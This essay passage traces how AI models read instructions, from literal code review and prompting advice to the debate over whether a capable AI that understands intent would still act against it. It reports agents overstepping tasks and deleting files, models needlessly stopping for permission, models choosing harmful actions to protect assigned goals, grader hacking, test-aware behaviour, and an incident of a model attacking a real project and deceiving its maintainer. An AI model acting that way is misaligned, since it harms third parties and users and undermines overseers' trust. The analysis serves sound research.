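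The third prompt can do more damage. Many companies have a model review new code for bugs, with instructions such as "only report high-severity issues". Anthropic says Opus 4.8 is better at finding bugs than earlier models, but that a team upgrading to it may see fewer bugs reported. The model may search just as thoroughly but leave out the bugs it judges not severe enough to report. The invented numbers below are for code with 20 real bugs, four of them serious.

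| | Older model | More literal model |
|---|---|---|
| Real bugs found | 12, including 3 serious | 16, including 4 serious |
| Real bugs reported | 10, including 3 serious | 4, all serious |
| False alarms reported | 5 | 1 |
| Share of reports that are real bugs | 67% | 80% |
| Share of all real bugs reported | 50% | 20% |
| Share of serious bugs reported | 75% | 100% |

The newer model follows the instruction better in every way, but a team that counts all the bugs reported to it will think the model has got worse.

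The team's instruction may never have described what it wanted. Someone might have written "only report high-severity issues" because their review tool kept flagging spacing and variable names. The older model dropped some of the trivia and still reported most of the real bugs, so the exaggeration did no harm until a newer model followed the instruction fully. Emphasis can cause the same problem. Developers wrote instructions like "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool" because older models didn't use their tools enough. Anthropic found that such instructions could make Opus 4.5 and 4.6 use tools too much, and it now recommends normal phrasing.

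For code review, Anthropic suggests asking the model to report every issue and estimate its severity, then filtering the list in a separate step. A team that wants a single step should name a concrete threshold, such as any bug that could make a test fail, because a word like "important" is too vague.

### Stated and unstated reasons

The only reason the companies give is predictability. Anthropic says the literalness of Opus 4.8 brings precision and "less thrash", and recommends it for carefully tuned prompts and for extracting data in a fixed format. For example, a company might use a model to extract only the total from each of 100,000 invoices. If the model adds a helpful note about the currency to 1% of its answers, an accounting program that accepts only a bare number will fail 1,000 times.

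OpenAI's results suggest that developers can gain a lot from a model that does what the prompt states. OpenAI added three short reminders to GPT-4.1's instructions, telling it to keep going until it had solved the problem, to look things up instead of guessing, and to plan before each step. The model's score on an internal version of SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well models repair real software, rose by close to 20%.

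This argument works best for developers, who can test a prompt on many examples and revise it before customers see the results. The shop owner with eight descriptions writes a prompt once and has no reason to tune it.

Complaints about unrequested work are a plausible second reason, though neither company gives them as a cause. Anthropic does acknowledge that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tended to overengineer by creating extra files or adding flexibility that nobody had requested. It also warns that Opus 4.6, without guidance, might delete files or post to outside services. Tang and colleagues also found that many developers objected to agents that went beyond the task. Anthropic announced the next model in the series, Opus 4.7, as literal.

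The order of events fits but also raises a difficulty, because Opus 4.5 and 4.6 came after the Claude 4 models, which Anthropic had already trained to follow instructions more precisely. So even a model trained for precision can carry out every stated instruction exactly and still add things of its own.

A third possible cause is the way companies train and test models. The cheapest way to check whether a model followed an instruction is with a program, which can confirm that a reply has three bullet points but not whether a fourth would have helped the reader. IFEval, a test that Google researchers published in 2023, uses about 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as writing more than 400 words or mentioning a keyword at least three times. In 2024, the Allen Institute for AI used checks of this kind in training, rewarding its open Tülu 3 models for passing them.

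We can only infer that OpenAI or Anthropic made models more literal by training them with automatic checks. Anthropic warns that Claude can focus on passing software tests at the expense of a general solution, which is what you would expect from such training. But instructions that a program can check are usually clear, and learning to obey a word limit doesn't obviously teach a model to change one product description out of eight.

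### From wording to initiative

In the same month that Anthropic announced a more literal Opus, OpenAI told developers to write less detailed prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, which Willison (2026) wrote about on April 25, recommends describing the result and letting the model choose the steps. A prompt for a customer-service agent might define success as deciding eligibility from the policy and account data, taking any action the policy allows, and asking for the smallest missing piece of information if there isn't enough evidence. OpenAI wanted developers to keep words like "always" and "never" for rules with no exceptions, such as safety rules.

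This doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 was less literal. OpenAI advised dropping the old step-by-step prompts partly because they could produce "overly mechanical answers", which happens only when a model follows the steps quite closely. The advice works because a literal reading does less harm when the prompt describes the purpose.

Anthropic gave similar advice for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. The company's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends giving the reason for a request as well as the request, and warns that instructions written for earlier models are often too prescriptive and can make the results worse. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) says that where a prompt leaves something open, Claude has to decide, using its "best guess" of what the user wants.

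The later guides are mostly about how much a model does without asking. The table lists the problems the two companies warn developers about.

| Model | Doing less than the user meant | Doing more than the user meant |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Sometimes suggests changes without making them | Adds files and features; Opus 4.6 may take steps that are hard to reverse |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Applies an instruction to one item only | None described |
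| Claude Fable 5 | Occasionally asks permission it doesn't need | Drafts an email nobody wanted; tidies nearby code |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Asks permission for work the user already requested | Fixes nearby code; saves too many tests |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Stops early; asks for unnecessary approvals | Starts more helper agents than the task needs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Proposes a next step and waits if the request is unclear | None described |

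Fable 5.1 has both faults. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, the model stops to ask "Shall I apply this?" about a step the user has already requested, and may also fix code the user never mentioned. Anthropic supplies a separate prompt for each problem. A developer can stop the unnecessary questions by telling the model that the user isn't watching and can't answer, but Anthropic notes that this may also make it less likely to ask about requests that really are ambiguous.

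Two months later, some of the advice had been reversed. The prompt against unrequested fixes had told Fable 5.1 to report nearby bugs and not repair them. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, from November 2026, lists a coding agent that "reports nearby problems without fixing them" among the behaviors developers may want to change. The guide also covers agents that hold back from routine work as caution builds up, and it advises developers to review instructions they wrote for earlier models.

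OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, also from November, has a similar purpose. When GPT-6.2 Astra isn't sure what the user intends, it may suggest a step and wait for approval. OpenAI suggests prompting it instead to make "reasonable, reversible assumptions", state them, and carry on, stopping only for things like a significant change in the task or a destructive action.

Stopping to ask now wastes more time because people watch their agents less. Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, told Willison that when the tool came out in February 2025 she read every permission request carefully and often refused. An unnecessary pause delayed her by a few seconds. If somebody leaves an agent to work overnight and it stops after ten minutes to ask an unnecessary question, the rest of the night is wasted. So Osmani (2026), in *Getting the most out of Opus 5.5 in Claude and Claude Code*, advises users to hand over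 the whole task at the start, describe what "done" looks like, and say when they want the model to stop and ask.

### Is literalness still rising?

The companies' documents suggest that models' literalness rose until about the middle of 2026 and then leveled off. Anthropic's overview of current models lists literal instruction-following as a topic for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, but not for any of their successors. The entry for Sonnet 5.5, from September, lists "initiative and scope" instead, and Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* doesn't include literal reading among its topics.

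That is weak evidence of a decline, because each guide mostly covers differences from the previous model and leaves out traits that stayed the same. The general advice for all current models still describes them as trained for precise instruction-following and still includes the example about suggesting changes. Neither company publishes how often its models read a request too narrowly.

The effort setting, which controls how much a model thinks and how long it spends on each turn, also seems to matter. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 most literal at low effort, where it keeps strictly to what the user asked. Fable 5 is more likely to tidy code unasked at high effort, and Fable 5.2 is more likely to stop early at low and medium effort. All three models do less at lower settings. Their literalness may be partly a way of saving work, since changing one product description takes less work than changing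 eight.

However, Zhang and colleagues found that agents overstepped about equally often with long and short reasoning. They didn't count extra tidying or neglected sections, so both findings could be right. Effort labels also aren't comparable across models, because "low" on one can involve more thinking than "low" on another. A team that raises the effort setting to fix overly narrow readings has to test whether that works on its own model.

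### What the companies say they want

Both companies have published general norms for their models, and neither set of norms calls for literalness. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, tells models to respect "the letter and spirit of instructions". Because developers can't anticipate everything, models should consider the context and the person's likely goals, but without overstepping. For agents that work on their own, the Model Spec adds an agreed scope, which covers which side effects are acceptable and when the agent must pause.

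In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally". In Anthropic's example, a user asks for a word that means "happy", and giving only one may be too literal, since the user might like several to choose from. If a user asks for help with the flow of an essay, rewriting its content would be too liberal.

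Both norms rule out the same mistakes. Anthropic's examples rely on judgment about what a person probably wants. OpenAI's agreed scope is easier to check afterward, but someone has to set the limits beforehand, and the model still needs judgment for anything the agreement leaves out.

By Anthropic's standard, moving the price in only one of eight descriptions looks too literal. The company could answer that the right reading depends on who is asking. The developer with 100,000 invoices wants the same format every time, so a literal reading works. The shop owner has a different purpose, and a model that was always literal would serve only the developer. In one of its sample prompts for Fable 5.1, Anthropic instructs the model to "read ambiguity the way a careful colleague would", which is close to the constitution's norm. Developers wouldn't need to add this instruction if the model already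 did so reliably.

### Is this the genie again?

A model that doesn't infer unstated requests sounds a lot like the cook with one lentil. The person giving the command again has to foresee everything, and the companies' sample prompts can look like drafts from the Open-Source Wish Project. The sample prompt against unrequested fixes tells Fable 5.1 not to repair, optimize or extend anything the task doesn't mention, and limits the number of tests it may save. It ends by reminding the model to implement everything requested, evidently in case the earlier clauses make it do too little.

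But such patches seem to work. Anthropic reports that the prompt substantially reduced unrequested additions without measurably lowering Fable 5.1's task completion rate. A few sentences can be enough because the model doesn't search for loopholes in them.

Explaining the purpose of an instruction also helps. Anthropic recommends replacing the bare instruction "NEVER use ellipses" with one explaining that software will read the reply aloud and can't pronounce ellipses, because Claude can generalize from the explanation. A model that knows the text is for listening might also avoid tables, even though the instruction doesn't mention them. A wish-granter indifferent to the purpose wouldn't use this information, so this kind of literalness looks more like ignorance of the purpose than indifference to it.

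The usual damage is also smaller than in the folktales, because doing too little is normally easier to fix than doing too much. Let p be the chance that a user wants something the prompt doesn't mention, c the cost of leaving it out if they do, and d the cost of including it if they don't. Including it is better on average when

p > d / (c + d)

Suppose a user needs one minute to send another message asking for a missing edit, but five minutes to find and undo an unwanted one. The model should then make an edit only if it is more than 83% sure that the user wants it, so literalness is a good policy here. Literalness can also restrain overeager agents. Stating a boundary sharply reduced overstepping in some tests, but this works only if the model keeps to the boundary.

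In a code review, by contrast, missing a bug is worse than giving an unnecessary warning. If a missed bug wastes an hour and an unnecessary warning wastes a minute, the model should report anything with more than a 1.6% chance of mattering. Omissions are also harder to notice in a review. The shop owner can see seven unchanged descriptions, but a programmer who reads a short list of bugs can't see the twelve the model found and didn't mention, and may conclude the code is safe to release.

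Reading instructions narrowly also makes an agent do less of what a request could cover, but it lets the agent do more under a ban, such as PocketOS's rule against destructive git commands. A careful employee would read permission to delete things narrowly and a ban on deleting things broadly, rather than reading both literally.

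## If a model understands what was meant, is the danger gone?

Explaining the reason for an instruction usually helps a language model follow it, which suggests that many of its mistakes come from not knowing the purpose. If ignorance were the only cause, literal-genie failures would disappear as models got better at understanding people. Researchers were arguing about whether understanding is enough long before language models could hold a conversation. Some think a machine clever enough to be dangerous would know what people meant and act on it, while others think it could know exactly what they meant and still do something else.

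### The nanny and the dopamine drip

In a common warning about advanced AI, people tell a superintelligent machine to make everyone happy, and it puts them on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to pleasure. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argued that this story contradicts itself. A machine that clever would know that its reasoning can go wrong, because its concepts are vague, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut some searches short. Its programmers' protest that they had never meant a drip would be good evidence of a mistake. The story works only if the machine doesn't care, which Loosemore thought would mean treating its conclusions as infallible while knowing that they aren't. He expected even a badly designed machine to notice the contradiction and "spontaneously self-modify to make itself safe".

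Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, had answered an earlier version of this argument in his 2013 essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care". He argued that programmers have to give a machine its goal before it is clever enough to help them choose one. If they get the goal slightly wrong, their error keeps shaping what the machine does "long after it's become smart enough to fully understand our values". The machine would understand the protest about the drip, but its goal was never to do what the programmers wanted.

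Suppose the programmers gave the machine a score for how much pleasure people feel. The numbers are invented.

| Plan | Score | Value to the programmers | The machine's estimate of that value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary help | 60 | +50 | +50 |
| Dopamine drip | 100 | −90 | −90 |

The machine's estimates are perfect. If it picks the plan with the highest score, it still chooses the drip, and more intelligence won't change that, because the estimates in the last column play no part in the choice. It would choose ordinary help if it picked the plan with the highest estimate instead. A machine that went by its estimates but wrongly put the drip at +70 would also choose the drip, but the programmers' protest would then save them. Loosemore's argument works for that machine, but not for one that goes by the score.

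Loosemore also suggested a check that compares the machine's plans with what the programmers said they intended. Yudkowsky had already objected that a machine built to maximize its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains until they approved. Loosemore asked why a machine that has to consult the programmers before acting would rewire their brains before asking. This is a good question if the check is a rule that the machine must consult them first, but not if their approval is just another quantity to maximize. Either way, somebody has to build the check correctly, since intelligence alone doesn't supply one.

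Loosemore was more farsighted about how people would build AI. He thought the warnings applied only to machines that reason with explicit symbols and pursue one stated goal. He preferred networks that balance many weak constraints at once, as he believed human minds do. He counted the roughly seven billion people then alive as working examples of that design, and he knew of no working example of the other. Language models are neural networks with no single written goal, so they are closer to the design he preferred.

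### What GPT-4 seemed to show

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 should make people at MIRI somewhat more optimistic. His argument depends on separating three things an AI might do:

- understand what people value
- give people a usable judgment of whether an outcome is good
- pursue good outcomes itself

Barnett agreed that MIRI had never doubted AI would manage the first and had always expected the last to be hard. But he thought that MIRI had also expected trouble with the judgment, and that GPT-4 was already nearly as good at it as an average person. Understanding alone wouldn't have been enough, because an AI that understood people might lie to them or say nothing. Besides answering questions, GPT-4, in Barnett's words, "literally executes your intended instructions in practice".

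Barnett cites a 2017 talk by Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher, as evidence of what MIRI had expected. Soares called the sorcerer's apprentice scene in *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse has a broom fill a cauldron, "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. Barnett didn't expect AI systems in the near future to fail dramatically at filling a cauldron or similar tasks. He concluded that the complexity of human values mainly shows that machines have to learn them, because nobody can write them out by hand.

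### Replies from MIRI

Yudkowsky objected, as he later did in an addition to his Outcome Pump essay, that he had never doubted a superintelligence could understand people. He wrote that getting something into an AI's preferences is "different from getting it into the AI's predictive model", and that only the first is hard. He compared progress on understanding to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Such a machine might well contain ball bearings, but rough bearings aren't the reason nobody can build one.

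Soares said the hard part was "singling out concepts that are robustly worth optimizing for", and had never been working out whom to call when a woman is in labor and your car has a flat tire. Such concepts would still lead to good results if a far more powerful machine pursued them as hard as it could. But he thought most of the overall difficulty lay in "pointing powerful cognition at anything at all".

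Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to get so good at language so early. But he still thought preferences are harder to instill than knowledge, because reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs. If an AI is wrong about chemistry, it makes bad predictions and training corrects it, but wanting the wrong thing doesn't make its predictions worse.

A critic in the same discussion objected that training can penalize bad behavior as easily as false statements. Bensinger answered with an example in which developers want an AI that maximizes the amount of diamond in the universe but get one that wants to calculate digits of pi. If the AI works out that its developers reward an interest in diamonds, it will act interested in them, and training will have no bad behavior to penalize.

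Barnett replied that he hadn't made the claim Yudkowsky was attacking. He had written at the outset that MIRI expected AI to understand human values. His evidence was that language models do what people intend, which takes more than understanding. A year later, he blamed the confusion partly on his own careless wording but kept his conclusion. Another participant questioned how much a source of judgments helps, since a machine could also phone a random number and ask whoever answers what is good. Someone else pointed out that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model's judgment can be part of the system that makes the decision.

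Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, accepted GPT-4 as some evidence for Barnett's view but explained its good sense differently. GPT-4 had learned to give answers that human raters liked, and raters dislike answers that lack common sense. A much stronger system that pursued the same approval would get it in ways the raters wouldn't want on reflection. This, he wrote, would bring people back to "the literal genie problem from a different angle". The system would follow the raters' verdicts to the letter instead of the user's request. The models that broke into Hugging Face to satisfy a grader did something similar.

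For about a year, the writer Gwern Branwen regularly asked ChatGPT for a poem that didn't rhyme, and it nearly always wrote one that did. It could identify which words rhymed, so the problem wasn't a lack of knowledge. An older, weaker model did the task easily, and Gwern blamed the training that had taught ChatGPT to write answers that raters liked. Nobody at OpenAI had wanted this result. The failure fits Bensinger's view that knowledge doesn't determine behavior, but it is much less serious than a hidden plan would be.

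### More recent positions

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers don't reliably get an AI that wants what they trained it to want. They compare training to evolution, as did an earlier MIRI document that Barnett quotes. That document points out that people who learn why natural selection made sex pleasurable don't then give up contraceptives, because understanding what evolution "intended" doesn't make them want to go along with it.

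By 2026, some optimists were going further than Barnett had. They argued that conveying human values to a computer, which had once looked impossible, was now partly solved because companies can describe in plain English how a model should behave and then train it to match. They didn't consider the problem fully solved, since users can still trick models out of that behavior and models sometimes depart from it unprompted.

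*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* proposes a less demanding standard, in which the motivations that matter most for safety are "the motivations to reject options for rogue behavior". An AI wouldn't have to want the same long-term future as people, or have humanlike reasons, as long as it rejected the dangerous options it actually met. The essay concedes that this leaves some of the standard worries unanswered. But this standard is more practical to test, because researchers can see whether an AI rejects an option, while its ultimate wants are hard to observe.

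### Recognizing a risk and taking it

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, compared what nine language models said about risky actions with what they did as agents. They began with 328 records of simulated runs in which an agent had done something risky, such as deleting files to free disk space without checking whether the files mattered. They turned each record into three tests.

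| Test | What the model saw | How it passed | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A short description of the situation and the action | By calling the action risky | Over 98% |
| Identification | The detailed record of the run | By calling the run risky | 78.2% |
| Execution | The record up to the point before the risky step | By continuing in a completely safe way | 13.3% |

The best model passed 25.6% of the execution tests and the worst passed 4.8%. The gap between identifying a risk and avoiding it was no smaller in more capable models. It was also about as large in DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length before it answers.

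The study's design exaggerates the gap between the question tests and the execution test. Every case was risky, so a model that answered yes to everything would have passed both question tests. The cases also came from runs in which agents had already gone wrong, and a model failed the execution test unless an AI judge gave it the highest safety score. The 13.3% figure is therefore a poor guide to ordinary work, and the models tested are now old.

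In a further, more informative experiment, Tang, Li and colleagues gave the same model a short description of the situation and had it review each proposed action and send risky ones back. This raised GPT-4o's pass rate from 9.1% to 72.3%, while adding safety instructions alone raised it to 53.6%. These results suggest that the models had usable knowledge they weren't applying. They also support Barnett's point that people can draw on a model's judgment, although someone had to arrange for the agent to consult it. The scores don't measure how much useful work the agents still finished.

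### Walking into walls

A model can fail to act on what it knows without having bad values. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) watched gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, move around a nine-by-nine grid where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In three cases they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its path and then walked into the wall.

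They also measured the gap across 3,194 moves. They used the model's internal activity to estimate where it represented itself as being, and its choices to estimate the value it assigned to each position. The gap is the value of the best move, given those estimates, minus the value of the move the model made. If going up is worth 0.9 and the model goes left, which is worth 0.5, the gap is 0.4.

The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. But the researchers' estimates of its position became less precise after reasoning, so a clearer picture of the grid probably doesn't explain the improvement. The figures are rough because, after reasoning, the estimated values predicted only 45.2% of the model's moves from new positions, compared with 25% for random guesses among four directions.

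This model didn't reliably act on what it knew, and thinking for longer helped, so it would be odd to say that it didn't care about walls. Some of the risky actions in the study by Tang, Li and colleagues may also have been failures to act on knowledge, though DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning didn't prevent them.

### Choosing harm with the facts in view

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, tested Qwen2.5-32B, an older open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They gave it choices in which it could protect its assigned goal only by doing something harmful. The stakes ranged from short delays to 100 deaths.

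They wrote short fictional scenarios for 94 of these conflicts, included all the relevant facts, and collected ten responses to each in two formats. When the model described its next action in a sentence, it chose the harmful one in 47.8% of responses. When it had to act by calling one of five tools, it did so in 73.8%. The facts and the stakes were the same in both formats, so a better understanding of the situation can't explain the difference.

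A separate test linked choices to actions more directly by having the model pick an option with a single letter and then call a tool. The researchers sometimes filled in the letter themselves to see what would follow each choice. The model took the harmful action about 98% of the time after a harmful choice and about 3% of the time after a refusal. So asking a model what it will do may predict its behavior much better than asking whether the action is risky.

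The model took the harmful action less often when it had to work more out for itself. In a simulated mailbox, it did so in 45.3% of runs when the prompt told it that this was the only way to protect its goal, 25.4% when it had to infer this from open messages, and 2.8% when it also had to find the messages. The last figure is less reassuring than it looks, because in 84% of those runs the model neither caused the harm nor refused to. Among the runs in which it did one or the other, roughly one in six ended in harm. A more capable model with the same inclinations would find the messages more often, and would probably do more harm.

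These rates come from one model and from scenarios that set a goal directly against a harm, so they don't apply to everyday requests. Unlike Bensinger's genie, the model gave harm to others some weight, though often less than a decent employee would. In the simplest version of the test, it was less willing to do harm when the harm was more severe and more willing when the goal mattered more. Those two factors explained a little over half of the variation in its choices on new conflicts.

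### The attack on a real project

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, acting as an AI agent, attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI. The project had nothing to do with the test, and the model used deception to pressure the project's maintainer. The model had internet access, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. The institute says no harm resulted.

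The institute published its findings in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. In replays of the scenario, the model attacked no less often when it was told that the target was a real, unrelated person. Yet when asked separately about such attacks, it often answered that they would be harmful. Anthropic's own account, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

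Of these cases, this one comes closest to a genie that knows but doesn't care. Hearing that the target was real would have stopped almost any competent person, but it made no difference to the model. But the model may not have believed it, since tests often include invented people. It also gave its opinion of such attacks separately, so it may never have had to reconcile that opinion with its actions.

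Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The lower rate could reflect better behavior, suspicion of a test, or both.

### Which side does the evidence support?

Misreading a request and not caring about its purpose are different faults. Barnett was right that misreading would become less of a problem. Agents still overstep ordinary requests fairly often, but taking the words literally, as Mickey's broom did, is no longer the usual explanation. Bensinger was also right that understanding doesn't guarantee good behavior. Qwen2.5-32B was told of the harms and often chose them anyway, and Mythos 5 kept attacking after being told whom it would hurt.

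Loosemore's prediction has held up least well, since neither model corrected itself. But he was writing about far more intelligent machines, and might say that these models aren't yet clever enough to notice the conflict.

Nothing in these studies shows a model with a settled aim of its own that it hides from its developers, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares fear most. The results look more like a mixture of tendencies, some of them good, and the balance changes with details such as whether the model has to write a sentence or call a tool. Such a mixture is still dangerous in an agent with real power. But a second check by the same model helped a good deal here, and it wouldn't be much use against a hidden aim.

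Barnett's view would be hard to defend if models went against instructions they clearly understood more often as they became more capable, and if explaining the purpose stopped helping. In the replays with Mythos 5, the explanation didn't help. However, newer models have lower attack rates, which is some evidence for Barnett's view.

It is harder to say what would count against MIRI's view. Barnett later asked Yudkowsky whether it would be enough for a model to do a wide range of remote jobs and pursue goals over several months as well as a very able person, while following instructions as intended and letting people switch it off. But MIRI's argument is mainly about machines much more intelligent than people, so good behavior from anything weaker doesn't refute it, and an AI that only pretended to want diamonds would also pass Barnett's test.

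Soares doubted that the next models, if trained only on text from before about 1990, would come up with the idea of having a superintelligent machine work out what people would want on reflection instead of giving it a fixed goal. He thought success would be at least some evidence that an AI could think deeply about the problem, but only loosely related to whether the AI would pursue the right things.

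A more useful test would compare a model's behavior when it thinks a situation is real with its behavior when it suspects a test. If the newer Claude models hold back even when convinced that the target is real, that would be evidence against the idea that good behavior in training is only a performance. If they hold back only when they suspect a test, Bensinger's worry would look much more serious.
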